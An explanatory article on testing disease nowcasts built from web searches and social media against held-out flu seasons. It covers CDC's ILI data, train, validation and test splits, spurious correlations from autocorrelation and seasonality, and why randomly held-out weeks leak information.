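# Validating disease nowcasts on held-out seasons

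## What a disease nowcast estimates and why it needs testing

A disease nowcast estimates how much illness there is now, before the official figure for the current week is complete. Official figures take time to collect from doctors, laboratories and hospitals. Web searches and social media posts are much quicker to count. For example, a search company can total yesterday's queries about flu symptoms this morning, and a nowcast can use that total to estimate the eventual official count. Researchers have tried this for many diseases, but most of the evidence comes from influenza, because it returns every year and has a long official record to check against.

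In the United States, the usual measure is the weekly percentage of visits to doctors that are for influenza-like illness (ILI). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects it from about 4,000 outpatient providers. CDC's methods guide, *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, defines ILI as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) plus a cough or a sore throat. Because the definition is based on symptoms, the percentage includes people who have some other virus. Before the 2021–22 season, the definition excluded patients with a known cause other than influenza, so the measure has changed slightly over the years.

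Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a copy of the weekly series back to 1997. For the first week of 2015, its *FluView (ILINet)* lists 31,483 ILI visits among 771,835 total visits, or 4.08%. CDC then weights each state by its population so that states with many participating providers don't count for too much. This raises the national figure to 4.21%.

CDC's reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday. Providers send in their reports by the following Tuesday afternoon and CDC publishes the figures that Friday, so someone who sees a doctor on a Sunday appears in them 12 days later. By the Thursday before the next release, the newest figure describes a week that ended 12 days earlier. Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues (2025), writing about surveillance for the US military in *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, put the usual delay at one to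 two weeks. The first published figure is also preliminary, because some providers report late or correct what they sent.

### From a search count to an estimate

Say it is a Friday in March, and 30 of every 100,000 searches this week have been about flu. That is the raw signal, and by itself it isn't a measure of illness. To turn it into one, a modeller goes back to past weeks for which both numbers exist, the search count and the official ILI percentage, and looks for the formula that best connects them. Suppose the best straight line is

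ILI% = 1 + 0.1 × (flu searches per 100,000).

The 1 is the expected level of ILI visits, in percent, when nobody is searching, and the 0.1 is the rise in ILI, in percentage points, that goes with each extra search per 100,000. This week's 30 searches per 100,000 give 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.0%. The modeller publishes 4.0% as the nowcast, preferably with a margin of error, and a week later CDC's first figure shows how far off it was.

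Real systems are more elaborate but work the same way. Delphi's *ILI Nearby Nowcast* combined several signals, including visits to Wikipedia articles and to CDC's own web pages, into one estimate of the ILI percentage. Its national estimates came seven days before the first official report. When that report is published on a Friday, the estimate comes out on the Friday of the week it covers, before the week ends on Saturday. For the first week of 2020, the system estimated 6.08%, with a standard deviation (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.13 percentage points. Delphi stopped updating the system in September 2022.

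The weak point is the formula that links search counts to official figures. The search counts and past official figures are known, but the formula assumes that people will search this winter much as they did in earlier ones. A burst of news coverage can break that assumption by prompting healthy people to search.

Data that arrives quickly also doesn't always give an early signal. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in England with a household infection survey over the winter of 2023–24. Growth in searches generally lagged growth in the symptoms, by about 5 days for cough and 12 for shortness of breath. The estimated lag for fever was 3 days, but this was uncertain enough that there may have been no lag. Lags of this size reduce the week or two that a nowcast is supposed to save.

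### Nowcasts, forecasts and corrections for late reports

Sources differ on whether a nowcast is a kind of forecast. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, treat it as one. They define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, based on data already observed, even if the thing being estimated is in the past. If it is May 1 and the case counts stop at April 1, an estimate for April 15 is a forecast of a past event, and they count a nowcast as this special case. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) distinguishes nowcasts from forecasts because a nowcast concerns events that have already happened, or are happening now, but are still hidden by reporting delays.

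In practice, the line between nowcasts and forecasts can blur. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that collects estimates each Wednesday of how common each coronavirus variant is, from 31 days back to 10 days ahead. For simplicity, the paper calls the estimates for all 42 days nowcasts. Under either definition, whoever makes the estimate doesn't yet have the true value, and for testing this matters more than the label.

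A bigger difference is in what people mean by "nowcast". Many epidemiologists use the word for correcting a case count for late reports, without using searches or posts. They estimate from past experience what share of cases has usually been reported by this point, then scale up the current count. Reporting delays range from days for influenza to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, which presents a set of tools for making these corrections.

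CDC's *Partnerships* describes a measles outbreak in South Carolina that ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and reached nearly 1,000 reported cases. In December the provisional counts were falling, but the model's corrected estimates indicated that the outbreak was probably still growing. Partly for that reason, the state maintained its staffing over the holidays and began hiring more investigators. When cases rose fast in early January, reports were less complete than the model predicted and it performed worse, though its estimates of the outbreak's size were still more accurate than the raw counts.

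This sort of nowcast can also fail if the pattern of delays changes, whereas a search-based nowcast depends on people's behaviour staying the same. Both need checking against the final figures. Rohrer, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*, used delay correction in New York City but could not tell at the time whether their estimates were accurate, and had to evaluate them afterwards.

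### Training, validation and test data

Testing a nowcast requires deciding which past data to use in building the model and which to keep out. For influenza, the natural unit for dividing the data is the season, the yearly epidemic period that runs roughly from October to May in the United States. Here is a made-up dataset of four winters, with three weeks from each (one in December, one in February, one in March).

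| Winter | Use | Flu searches per 100,000 | Official ILI% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 10, 40, 20 | 2.0, 4.8, 3.1 |
| 2 | Training | 15, 50, 25 | 2.4, 6.1, 3.6 |
| 3 | Validation | 12, 32, 22 | 2.4, 4.5, 3.3 |
| 4 | Test | 14, 60, 30 | 2.2, 6.1, 3.6 |

Winters 1 and 2 are the training data, which the modeller uses to choose the model's inputs and estimate its coefficients. The line given earlier, 1 + 0.1 × searches, is the best straight line through these six weeks, with an average error of 0.1 percentage points. This error measures the model's in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data it was built on.

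An alternative to fitting a line is to find the training week with the nearest search count and repeat that week's official figure. This nowcast is never wrong on winters 1 and 2, because the nearest week to each training week is that week itself. It would therefore be rated perfect if in-sample fit were the standard.

The modeller keeps winter 3, the validation data, out of the fitting but uses it to choose between versions. On winter 3, the lookup rule misses by 0.5 points on average and the line by 0.2, so the modeller picks the line. But 0.2 is a slightly optimistic estimate of the line's error, because the modeller used winter 3 to choose it. If there were twenty versions instead of two, the best score on winter 3 would depend a good deal on luck.

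The remaining winter, winter 4, is the test data. It has played no part in any choice, and the modeller opens it only to measure the finished model. The line gives 2.4, 7.0 and 4.0 against official figures of 2.2, 6.1 and 3.6, the last of which is for the March week followed above. The average error is 0.5 points, five times the error on the training weeks. This is the out-of-sample error, a model's error on data that had no role in building it, and it is the relevant figure for anyone planning to use the nowcast next winter.

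Sheldon's lecture slides, *Methodology* (2014), reproduce a textbook page by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman on the same three-way division. Hastie and his coauthors advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Anyone who repeatedly uses it to choose the best-scoring model will underestimate that model's error, sometimes by a lot. Sheldon also warns that people use "validation" and "test" inconsistently, so it is worth checking how a given paper used its held-out data.

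A nowcasting model needs to be tested on new weeks because a nowcast is useful only for weeks whose official figure is still missing, and calling the model predictive is a claim about those weeks. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines predictive power as performance on new data and notes that accuracy measures computed from the fitted data tend to be too optimistic. It also calls it a common misconception that a model's power to explain reveals its power to predict. Even if searches rose and fell with flu in winters 1 and 2, they may not do so in winter 4.

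Lauer and colleagues' study of dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe mosquito-borne disease, shows the gap between fitting past data and predicting new data, although it tested yearly forecasts and not nowcasts. They used figures from 76 provinces of Thailand, comparing 202 models on the years 2000 to 2009 and setting aside 2010 to 2014 as test data. Within the first period, error on the fitted data kept falling as they added inputs, so choosing by in-sample fit would have given them a model with 14. When they instead left out one year at a time and predicted it from the other nine, the best model had 5 inputs. They then tested that model and a much simpler one, with a single input, on the later years. The single-input model was more accurate, with about 20% less error than a baseline that repeated each province's median rate over the previous ten years.

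### How often researchers test

All this is standard statistical advice, but nowcasting papers have often ignored it. The best-known count comes from *Enhancing disease surveillance with novel data streams* (2015), by Althouse, Scarpino and a large group of colleagues, including CDC and Google staff. They define novel data streams as those "whose content is initiated directly by the user (patient) themselves". This includes searches, tweets, Wikipedia page views, restaurant reservations and sales of non-prescription medicines. It excludes medical records, emergency visits, school absences and prescription sales, either because the patient doesn't create them directly or because health professionals already maintain them.

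For testing, it makes sense to define a new data stream more broadly, as any data that modellers use as a sign of illness but that nobody collected for disease surveillance. This definition includes school absences and prescription sales, which the narrower one excluded. Wastewater meets neither definition because laboratories collect it for surveillance, but it belongs in the discussion because it is a newer source and modellers still have to estimate how it relates to the official figures.

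Althouse and colleagues went through 66 published papers that used novel data streams for surveillance. Only 27 of them (41%) performed any validation. One stated that its source code was available, and none publicly shared the data behind its analysis, so outsiders would have struggled to run the missing tests themselves. "Any validation" is also a low bar, and says nothing about whether a paper held out a whole season. The group was writing in the wake of Google Flu Trends, the search-based system that Google had launched in 2008 and that later went badly wrong, and it called for stricter standards, including a final dataset that researchers use only once. (They call this a validation set; in the terms above it is test data.)

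Recent reviews only partly show whether practice has improved since, and they cover other diseases. Qi, Nobel and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, searched the literature up to September 2025, more than a decade after the earlier survey, and found 19 studies that forecast diarrhoea across whole populations. Three of the 19 (16%) tested their forecasts on later periods kept out of the model. Most relied on how well the model matched the data already in hand, which is not a substitute for such a test. The 16% can't be compared directly with the earlier 41%, because Qi and colleagues applied a stricter test to a different disease, and few of the studies, if any, were nowcasts built on searches or posts.

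Another systematic review, *Computational forecasting using Swedish data in the vaccination phase*, found only six eligible COVID-19 studies from 2021 and 2022, too few to support a general rate.

Individual papers show that flu nowcasts can be tested across several seasons. *Learning from pandemics* tested nowcasting models based on search terms identified during the 2009 flu pandemic on six later seasonal periods of differing intensity. A model that used one cluster of related terms did better than one that used all the terms.

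## How a model can fit past seasons and still fail to predict

A model can fit past flu seasons closely for reasons that have nothing to do with flu. It may have so many inputs that some match the past by chance, or the modeller may have searched thousands of signals and picked the one that happened to fit best. Disease figures change slowly from week to week, so a long record contains much less evidence than its number of weeks suggests, and chance matches are more likely than they appear. Flu also peaks in winter, so anything else that peaks in winter will seem to track it.

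### Useless inputs improve the fit

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the official figures that a model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Suppose a modeller tries to match n weeks of ILI figures using p inputs that are really just random numbers. The modeller uses least squares, the standard method of choosing coefficients to make the squared errors as small as possible. If the weeks are independent of each other, the average R² is

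expected R² = p / (n − 1).

If a model is fitted to 31 weeks of flu data using 10 inputs that are just random numbers, those inputs will appear to explain, on average, 10/30, or a third, of the variation in flu.

*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states that the squared correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, which has a mean of 1/(n − 1). With 31 weeks of data, one useless input therefore explains 1/30 of the variation on average. Each extra input explains another 1/30 on average, until 30 inputs fit the 31 weeks exactly, whatever the figures were. Many papers report a corrected R², which adjusts for this. Here the correction turns 0.33 into 0, as it should, but only because the weeks are independent.

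The useless inputs also make the model worse on new data. Statisticians call the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data its optimism. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gives the standard formula:

error on new data − error on training data = 2σ² × df.

Both errors are squared errors, added up over the n weeks and averaged over many imaginary repeats of the data. σ² is the variance of the unpredictable noise in the official figures. The last term, df, stands for degrees of freedom and measures how closely the fitted values follow the data. It equals the covariance between each week's official figure and the model's fitted value, summed over all the weeks and divided by σ². For least squares with a fixed set of inputs, df is the number of coefficients.

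A model with ten useless inputs and a constant has 11 coefficients. With σ² = 1 and 31 weeks of training data, its expected squared error is 0.65 per training week and 1.35 per new week. Always predicting the average of the 31 past weeks gives an expected squared error of 1.03 per new week. The model appears to explain a third of the variation in the training weeks, but its expected error on new weeks is 31% higher than that of a model with no inputs.

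The lookup rule described earlier is an extreme case because it reproduces every training week exactly, using one degree of freedom per week. Its expected squared error on new data is therefore 2σ² per week, twice the error of predicting with the true underlying level.

Even this formula understates a nowcast's error. Its "new data" are new outcomes at the same input values, as if next winter's search counts would exactly repeat last winter's and only the noise would change. *On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression* (2022) points out that this may be a poor guide to how a model will do on future input values. If the 10 useless inputs are normally distributed and also take new values, the model's expected squared error is 53% above that of the simple average.

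More data would help a great deal if the weeks were independent. With 310 weeks, the same 10 inputs would give an expected R² of only 0.03.

### Neighbouring weeks repeat each other

Weekly disease figures aren't independent. If influenza-like illness (ILI) is high this week, it will probably be high next week too, and the same goes for flu searches. This tendency, called autocorrelation, makes accidental matches between two series much more common.

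In a classic 1926 paper, *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the British statistician G. Udny Yule compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. By the usual calculation for 46 independent observations, the odds against getting this by chance were many millions to one, but Yule thought it was "simply sheer nonsense". Both series had drifted downwards for decades, so each year's value was close to the previous year's, whereas the usual calculation assumes that the years are independent.

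One way to allow for this is to work out how many independent observations would be as informative as the actual series. The answer is the effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the simplest version to a 1935 paper by Bartlett:

effective sample size = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

Here a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series, the correlations between each week's value and the next week's. For 128 weeks, about four flu seasons, with a = b = 0.9, the effective sample size is 128 × 0.19/1.81, or about 13 independent observations.

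The formula assumes that the two series are unrelated and that each week depends on the past only through the week before. Real flu data also have a yearly cycle, so 13 is a rough figure. Such a loss is not unusual. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that 40 years of monthly climate data, or 480 observations, can be equivalent to only about 50 independent ones under one pattern of autocorrelation and 25 under another.

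Chance correlations between unrelated series are typically around 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, which is 0.09 for 128 independent weeks and 0.27 if autocorrelation reduces the effective sample size to 13. For 128 weeks, the usual test at the 5% level treats any correlation above about 0.17 as significant, so unrelated autocorrelated series will often pass it by chance. To keep false alarms to about 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.54.

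Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, measured how often this happens by simulating pairs of unrelated series 1,000 times. When both series had an autocorrelation of 0.9, about half the pairs looked significant at the 5% level. At 0.75, about 30% did. When only one series was autocorrelated, the rate stayed near 5%, which agrees with Bartlett's formula because the product of the two autocorrelations is then zero. But ILI and search counts are both autocorrelated. A standard correction for autocorrelation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With 100 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.9, 31% of the unrelated pairs still looked significant.

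The false alarm rate was about the same for 10,000 observations as for 100. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (Ernst and Huang, 2023) confirms that chance correlations between series of this kind shrink towards zero as the record gets longer. But the threshold that the usual test applies shrinks at the same rate, so a longer record doesn't make the test more reliable.

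Correlations between unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, don't shrink as the series get longer. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated unrelated random walks of 50 steps and used some of them as predictors of another in a regression.

| Unrelated series used as inputs | Runs in which the fit looked significant | Average corrected R² |
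|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 |

The corrected R² should have averaged zero in every row. It adjusts for the number of inputs but treats the 50 steps as independent observations.

Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, have the same problem. Xie and Zhu (2026) examined two of them in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*. For long independent walks, Spearman's correlation settles at a typical size of 0.47 and Kendall's at 0.33, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary correlation (a variance of about 0.241). As the walks get longer, the probability that the usual tests wrongly find them related approaches 100%.

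Flu falls back to a low level every summer, so it isn't a random walk, and these results overstate the danger for a model fitted to many years of data. They are more relevant to a model fitted to a few months of one season, when ILI may only rise.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

So far we have assumed that the inputs are useless and that the modeller hasn't searched for ones that match by chance. In practice, people who build nowcasts from searches or posts start with a huge pool of candidates and keep those that best match the official figures. We can estimate how well the best candidates would match if all of them were worthless.

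The starting point is a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *Assessing time series correlation significance* sets out. If r is the correlation between two unrelated sets of n independent observations, then

z = √(n − 3) × arctanh(r)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, where arctanh(r) is half the natural logarithm of (1 + r)/(1 − r). A single z exceeds 3.09 only once in 1,000 tries. Among 1,000 candidates, there will therefore be about one above that level, and the largest of the 1,000 averages 3.24. Turning this back into a correlation gives

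best r ≈ tanh(3.24 / √(n − 3)).

A modeller who screened 1,000 unrelated but smooth series against four flu seasons should expect the best one to correlate with influenza-like illness (ILI) at about 0.76. This estimate uses the effective sample size of 13.4. If the 128 weeks were independent, the expected best correlation would be 0.28, which is weak.

This calculation is rough. Fisher's transformation is less accurate for small samples, and using an effective sample size in it is a further approximation. The calculation also treats the candidates as independent, but queries such as "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu" rise and fall together, so 1,000 real queries give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a high correlation by luck. A modeller who also accepts strong negative correlations has twice as many chances, which raises the best correlation (ignoring its sign) to about 0.79. With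 50 million independent candidates, the number of queries Google searched to build Flu Trends, the same calculation gives more than 0.9.

Combining several variables that match the outcome by chance raises the correlation further. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows by simulation that the best combination of four variables unrelated to an outcome can correlate very highly with it, and that the best single-variable correlation also grows with the number of variables available.

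The optimism formula still applies after a search like this, but df is no longer the number of coefficients in the final model. Tibshirani simulated a problem with 20 observations and 10 candidate inputs, using a method that picks the best-fitting subset. When the method kept slightly fewer than 3 inputs on average, it used about 9 degrees of freedom. Counting the coefficients in the final model would therefore have given only about a third of the true optimism. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) points out that even if the modeller uses the outcome only to decide how many inputs to keep, the degrees of freedom must include that decision.

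The lasso, a popular technique that selects inputs while shrinking their coefficients towards zero, has degrees of freedom equal to the average number of inputs it selects. Searching for which inputs to include adds degrees of freedom, but according to Tibshirani, the shrinkage exactly offsets this increase. This makes the lasso's training error less misleading than that of the best-subset method, though the result assumes independent noise, which weekly flu data don't have.

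When a model's inputs are chosen by searching for a good fit, a sensible benchmark is the best fit that the same search would find in unrelated data. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) applies this to a study of gene activity in which a model with 25 selected inputs had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. The benchmark is the best fit from 25 inputs chosen from an equally large pool of irrelevant ones. If the real correlation doesn't exceed the 90th or 95th percentile of those chance results, it is hard to call impressive.

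Randomly shuffling the weeks of one series to make unrelated data is a mistake for a nowcast, because it destroys the autocorrelation that made accidental matches likely, so the benchmark comes out too low. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, keep the weeks in order and slide one series backwards and forwards against the other. They count how many alignments give a correlation at least as strong as the true alignment, including the true one itself, then divide by one more than the maximum shift. With shifts of up to 19 weeks each way, there are 39 alignments. If the true one gives the strongest correlation, the result is 1/20, just enough to pass at the 5% level.

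That works for one pair of series but not for a large search. With 1,000 candidates, a standard correction lowers the limit from 5% to 0.005%, and reaching it would take shifts of up to 19,999 weeks, or about 380 years, in each direction. The proof also requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its probability distribution stays the same over time. A series that peaks every January isn't stationary.

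### Everything that peaks in winter

The accidental matches described so far tend to disappear as the record gets longer, at least for series that keep returning to a normal level. Matches that come from a shared season persist because the season repeats every year.

Suppose two series each follow a smooth yearly wave, and one peaks four weeks after the other. Their correlation over any number of complete years is cos(2π × 4/52), or 0.89. One might be flu and the other searches for basketball, whose season in the United States roughly coincides with flu's. Researchers have deliberately fitted flu models to unrelated data, including artificial sine waves and tweets about zombies.

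Data from only part of the year can show a correlation that is absent over the full year. Yule showed this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, whose correlation over a complete cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, both waves are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is close to either +1 or −1. If one yearly wave peaks in mid-October and the other in mid-January, the first falls while the second rises between those dates, and their correlation is −0.92. A modeller with data from only those three months could conclude that the two are strongly related.

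Granger and Newbold recommended comparing the changes in two series as well as their levels, which often works well for drifting series. They cite an attempt to explain British consumer spending between 1947 and 1962, in which the corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the yearly changes. In their own simulations, using changes instead of levels reduced the average corrected R² for unrelated random walks to about zero.

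Taking week-to-week differences does much less to remove a shared seasonal pattern. As Yule noted, the differences between successive points on a sine wave form another sine wave with the same period. If basketball searches and flu both rise in December and fall in March, their weekly changes will also move together. A better check is to subtract the normal level for that week of the year from both series and see whether the remainders still move together. In a mild winter, flu searches should be lower than normal, but basketball searches shouldn't. However, four seasons provide only four winters to compare, regardless of the number of weekly data points.

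Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, proposed a measure for the risk that a model is right for the wrong reasons. They split the weekly count for a signal, such as visits to a Wikipedia article, into three parts. The first is the activity that infections cause (u). The second is systematic noise (δ), such as visits prompted by news coverage, and the third is random noise (ε). The signal's deceptiveness in that week is the share that is noise:

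deceptiveness = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|).

A signal's deceptiveness runs from 0, when infections cause all of its activity, to 1, when they cause none. Over a longer period, it is the highest value in any week, since a signal that fails for one month can ruin the estimates for that month. A whole model's deceptiveness is similarly the share of its estimate that comes from noise, so giving deceptive signals small coefficients can reduce it.

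Their clearest example is rabies. People requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times in 2013, a year with two cases in the United States. Even if each case had led to 1,000 visits, the article's deceptiveness as a signal of US rabies would have been 0.999. Fitting a model could still produce a weighting of such pages that matched the case counts, because fitting relies on correlation and can't test what caused the visits.

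A signal may also mislead for only part of the year. Priedhorsky and colleagues compared US searches for "flu" with ILI and found that the two diverged early in the season, perhaps because of publicity for vaccination. One possible fix they show is to replace the misleading weeks with a straight line between the weeks on either side. Another is to replace the raw query with Google's count of searches that its software classifies as being about the disease.

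Nobody can observe deceptiveness directly. The Wikipedia logs record total visits to each article but not the reasons for them, so even perfect official figures wouldn't reveal the split between u and δ. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest using clues such as whether an article's subject is related to the disease, and report that limiting Wikipedia models to related articles reduced error in their earlier work. This would exclude basketball but not the rabies article, since its subject is the disease itself.

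The formula also overstates the harm from steady noise. If an article gets 1,000 irrelevant visits every week and between 0 and 200 from people with flu, its deceptiveness is never below 0.83, yet a model could subtract the constant 1,000 and predict well. Noise harms predictions mainly when it changes, such as when a celebrity falls ill or a search engine starts suggesting flu queries to people who hadn't asked for them. Deceptiveness is therefore more useful as a way to think about a signal than as a score to calculate.

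### What a correlation with past seasons is good for

Correlation with past seasons is still useful for choosing what to include in a model. Wikipedia has about 40 million articles across all its languages, and a model can't sensibly include them all. Priedhorsky and colleagues say the usual solution is to cut the list to tens or hundreds before fitting anything, by dropping articles that are on unrelated subjects or correlate too weakly with the official figures. Yuan and Shou likewise describe correlation as a starting point for later modelling and experiments.

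The correlation only has to be good enough here to discard most of the useless queries. A query that barely moved with ILI over several winters is unlikely to help much by itself, although it might still be useful with a time lag or alongside other signals. A query with a high correlation is worth a closer look. If it ranked first out of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.7, luck is enough to explain it. At 0.95, luck is much less likely, but the query and ILI could still be correlated just because both rise every winter. The modeller should therefore check whether the query was also more common in bad winters than in mild ones, and whether sick people have a plausible reason to search for it.

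Priedhorsky and colleagues recommend choosing signals with both a high correlation and a low estimated deceptiveness. They also want modellers to try their methods on simulated outbreaks, where the true number of infections is known, and to explain why a model should keep working, since past performance alone doesn't establish this.

Screening search queries is a modelling choice. If a modeller picks 50 queries by their correlation with ILI over ten winters, none of those winters can serve as test data, even if the modeller fits the coefficients on only eight of them.

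## Why randomly held-out weeks are too easy a test

Setting aside a whole winter leaves much less data for fitting when the record covers only four or five. Modellers often use cross-validation instead, which lets them test on every week of the record without testing a model on the weeks used to fit it. They usually pick the held-out weeks at random. For flu, that makes the test much too easy, because the weeks just before and after a held-out week are usually still in the training data.

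### How cross-validation works

In k-fold cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into k groups of about the same size, called folds. With 10 folds and a 34-week season, each fold contains three or four weeks. The modeller then takes these steps:

1. Set fold 1 aside and fit the model to the other nine folds.
2. Use the fitted model to estimate ILI for the weeks in fold 1 from their search counts.
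3. Do the same for each of the other folds, fitting the model afresh each time.
4. Compare all 34 estimates with the official figures.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which every week is its own fold. For a 34-week season, the modeller fits 34 models, each to 33 weeks, and uses each one to estimate the week left out.

Both methods work well if the observations are independent. If each row of data is a different, unrelated patient, then predicting one patient from the rest is a fair test of how well the model will predict the next one. But weeks of flu data are autocorrelated, so the training data contains nearby weeks that are similar to the held-out week.

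### Filling in the gaps of an epidemic curve

Here are nine weeks from an invented flu season. The third column is the average of the official figures for the week before and the week after.

| Week | Official ILI% | Average of neighbours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
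| 7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2.6 | – | – |

Averaging the neighbouring weeks gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points without using any searches or posts. This method would work about as well on any smooth curve, but it is useless as a nowcast because in week 6 nobody has the figure for week 7. Someone who could only repeat the previous week's figure would be off by 0.8 points on average over the same seven weeks.

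When the weeks of a 34-week season are split randomly into ten folds, a held-out week in the middle of the season has about an 85% chance of having both neighbouring weeks in the training data, and over a 99% chance of having at least one.

A model based on searches can recover the neighbouring ILI figures through its inputs, even though it doesn't use them directly. Suppose every input changes smoothly, so that its value in week 6 is about halfway between its values in weeks 5 and 7. A linear model's estimate for week 6 is then about halfway between its estimates for those weeks. If the model has enough inputs to fit the training weeks closely, those two estimates will be close to the official 5.2% and 4.8%, so the estimate for week 6 will be about 5.0%. This works for inputs on any subject, as long as they are smooth and there are plenty of them.

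### Predicting flu from zombies and sine waves

Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, tested this on real flu data. They collected 238,506,796 tweets from the continental United States between 2 October 2011 and 26 May 2012, a single 34-week season, and tried to match CDC's weekly ILI percentage using four kinds of input:

- **Flu tweets**, which contained "flu", "cough", "fever", "headache" or "head ache".
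- **All tweets**, on any subject.
- **Zombie tweets**, which contained "zombie", "zed", "undead" or "living dead".
- **Sine waves**, 1,000 artificial curves with random wavelengths and a little added noise, which had no connection with Twitter at all.

For each set of tweets, the inputs were the weekly frequencies of its 1,000 most common words. Bodnar and Salathé tried several methods that earlier papers had used. The simplest was a regression on one number, the count of matching tweets. Another used the single word that best matched the training weeks. A third, multivariable regression, combined many words. The fourth, support vector regression, ignores errors smaller than a set margin and otherwise keeps the fitted function as flat as possible, so it can handle far more inputs than weeks.

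They ran 10-fold cross-validation 100 times with different random folds. They also ran it using the ten regions for which CDC reports ILI as the folds, training the model on nine regions and estimating the tenth. The table gives the average correlation between the estimates and official ILI.

| Method | Held out | Flu tweets | All tweets | Zombie tweets | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet count | Random weeks | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
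| Best single word | Random weeks | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Multivariable regression | Random weeks | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Support vector regression | Random weeks | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Best single word | One region | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Multivariable regression | One region | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Support vector regression | One region | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

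With random weeks held out, support vector regression did about as well with zombie tweets (0.74) as with flu tweets (0.76), and better with sine waves (0.88). A paper that reported only the 0.76 would have looked like decent evidence that Twitter can track flu.

The number of zombie tweets had almost no correlation with flu (0.01), so people evidently weren't tweeting about zombies because they were ill. The model scored high only when it could choose or combine words from those tweets. Some of the words may have indicated the time of year, as "Halloween" and "Christmas" would.

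The single-word result is especially worrying because Bodnar and Salathé correctly chose the word using only the training weeks, and the best zombie word (0.80) still beat the best flu word (0.69). A word that happens to rise and fall with flu over 30 training weeks will probably also match the three or four held-out weeks scattered among them. The chance matches described in the previous section can therefore also pass random cross-validation.

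Bodnar and Salathé suggest interpolation between neighbouring weeks as one explanation for these results. Another is that the models picked up tweets about other events that happened around the flu peak, which the two researchers wouldn't expect to predict flu in other years. Flu tweets may well contain information about flu, but this test can't detect it, since inputs with no information do just as well. Bodnar and Salathé propose using such nonsense inputs as a minimum standard. If a model does only slightly better with relevant data than with irrelevant data, its fit probably has little to do with the tweets.

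### Why holding out a region also leaks

When Bodnar and Salathé held out whole regions, every correlation fell. Support vector regression dropped to 0.45 for flu tweets and 0.43 for zombie tweets. But the correlation for sine waves was still 0.71, so information was still leaking between the training and test data.

Flu rises and falls at similar times across the country. When Bodnar and Salathé estimated each region's ILI from the other nine regions' same-week figures, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.98. These seem to be in-sample fits, so even nine useless inputs would give a correlation of about 0.5 over 34 independent weeks. But nine of the ten regions had correlations of 0.87 or above, so most of the similarity is probably real.

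A model trained on nine regions has therefore already been fitted to something close to the tenth region's epidemic curve. It can predict that curve if its inputs identify the week. The artificial data did identify it, because each sine wave had the same wavelength in every region and only the noise differed. The model could learn from nine regions that a certain combination of wave heights goes with high ILI, and the same combination would appear in the tenth region in the same week.

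*On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) names two kinds of leakage. Temporal leakage occurs when information from the future gets into training, and cross-sectional leakage occurs when the same or similar units, such as regions, are in both the training and test data. Randomly splitting a table of regions and weeks causes both. Holding out one region keeps its figures out of training, but the training data still includes similar regions and their figures for later weeks.

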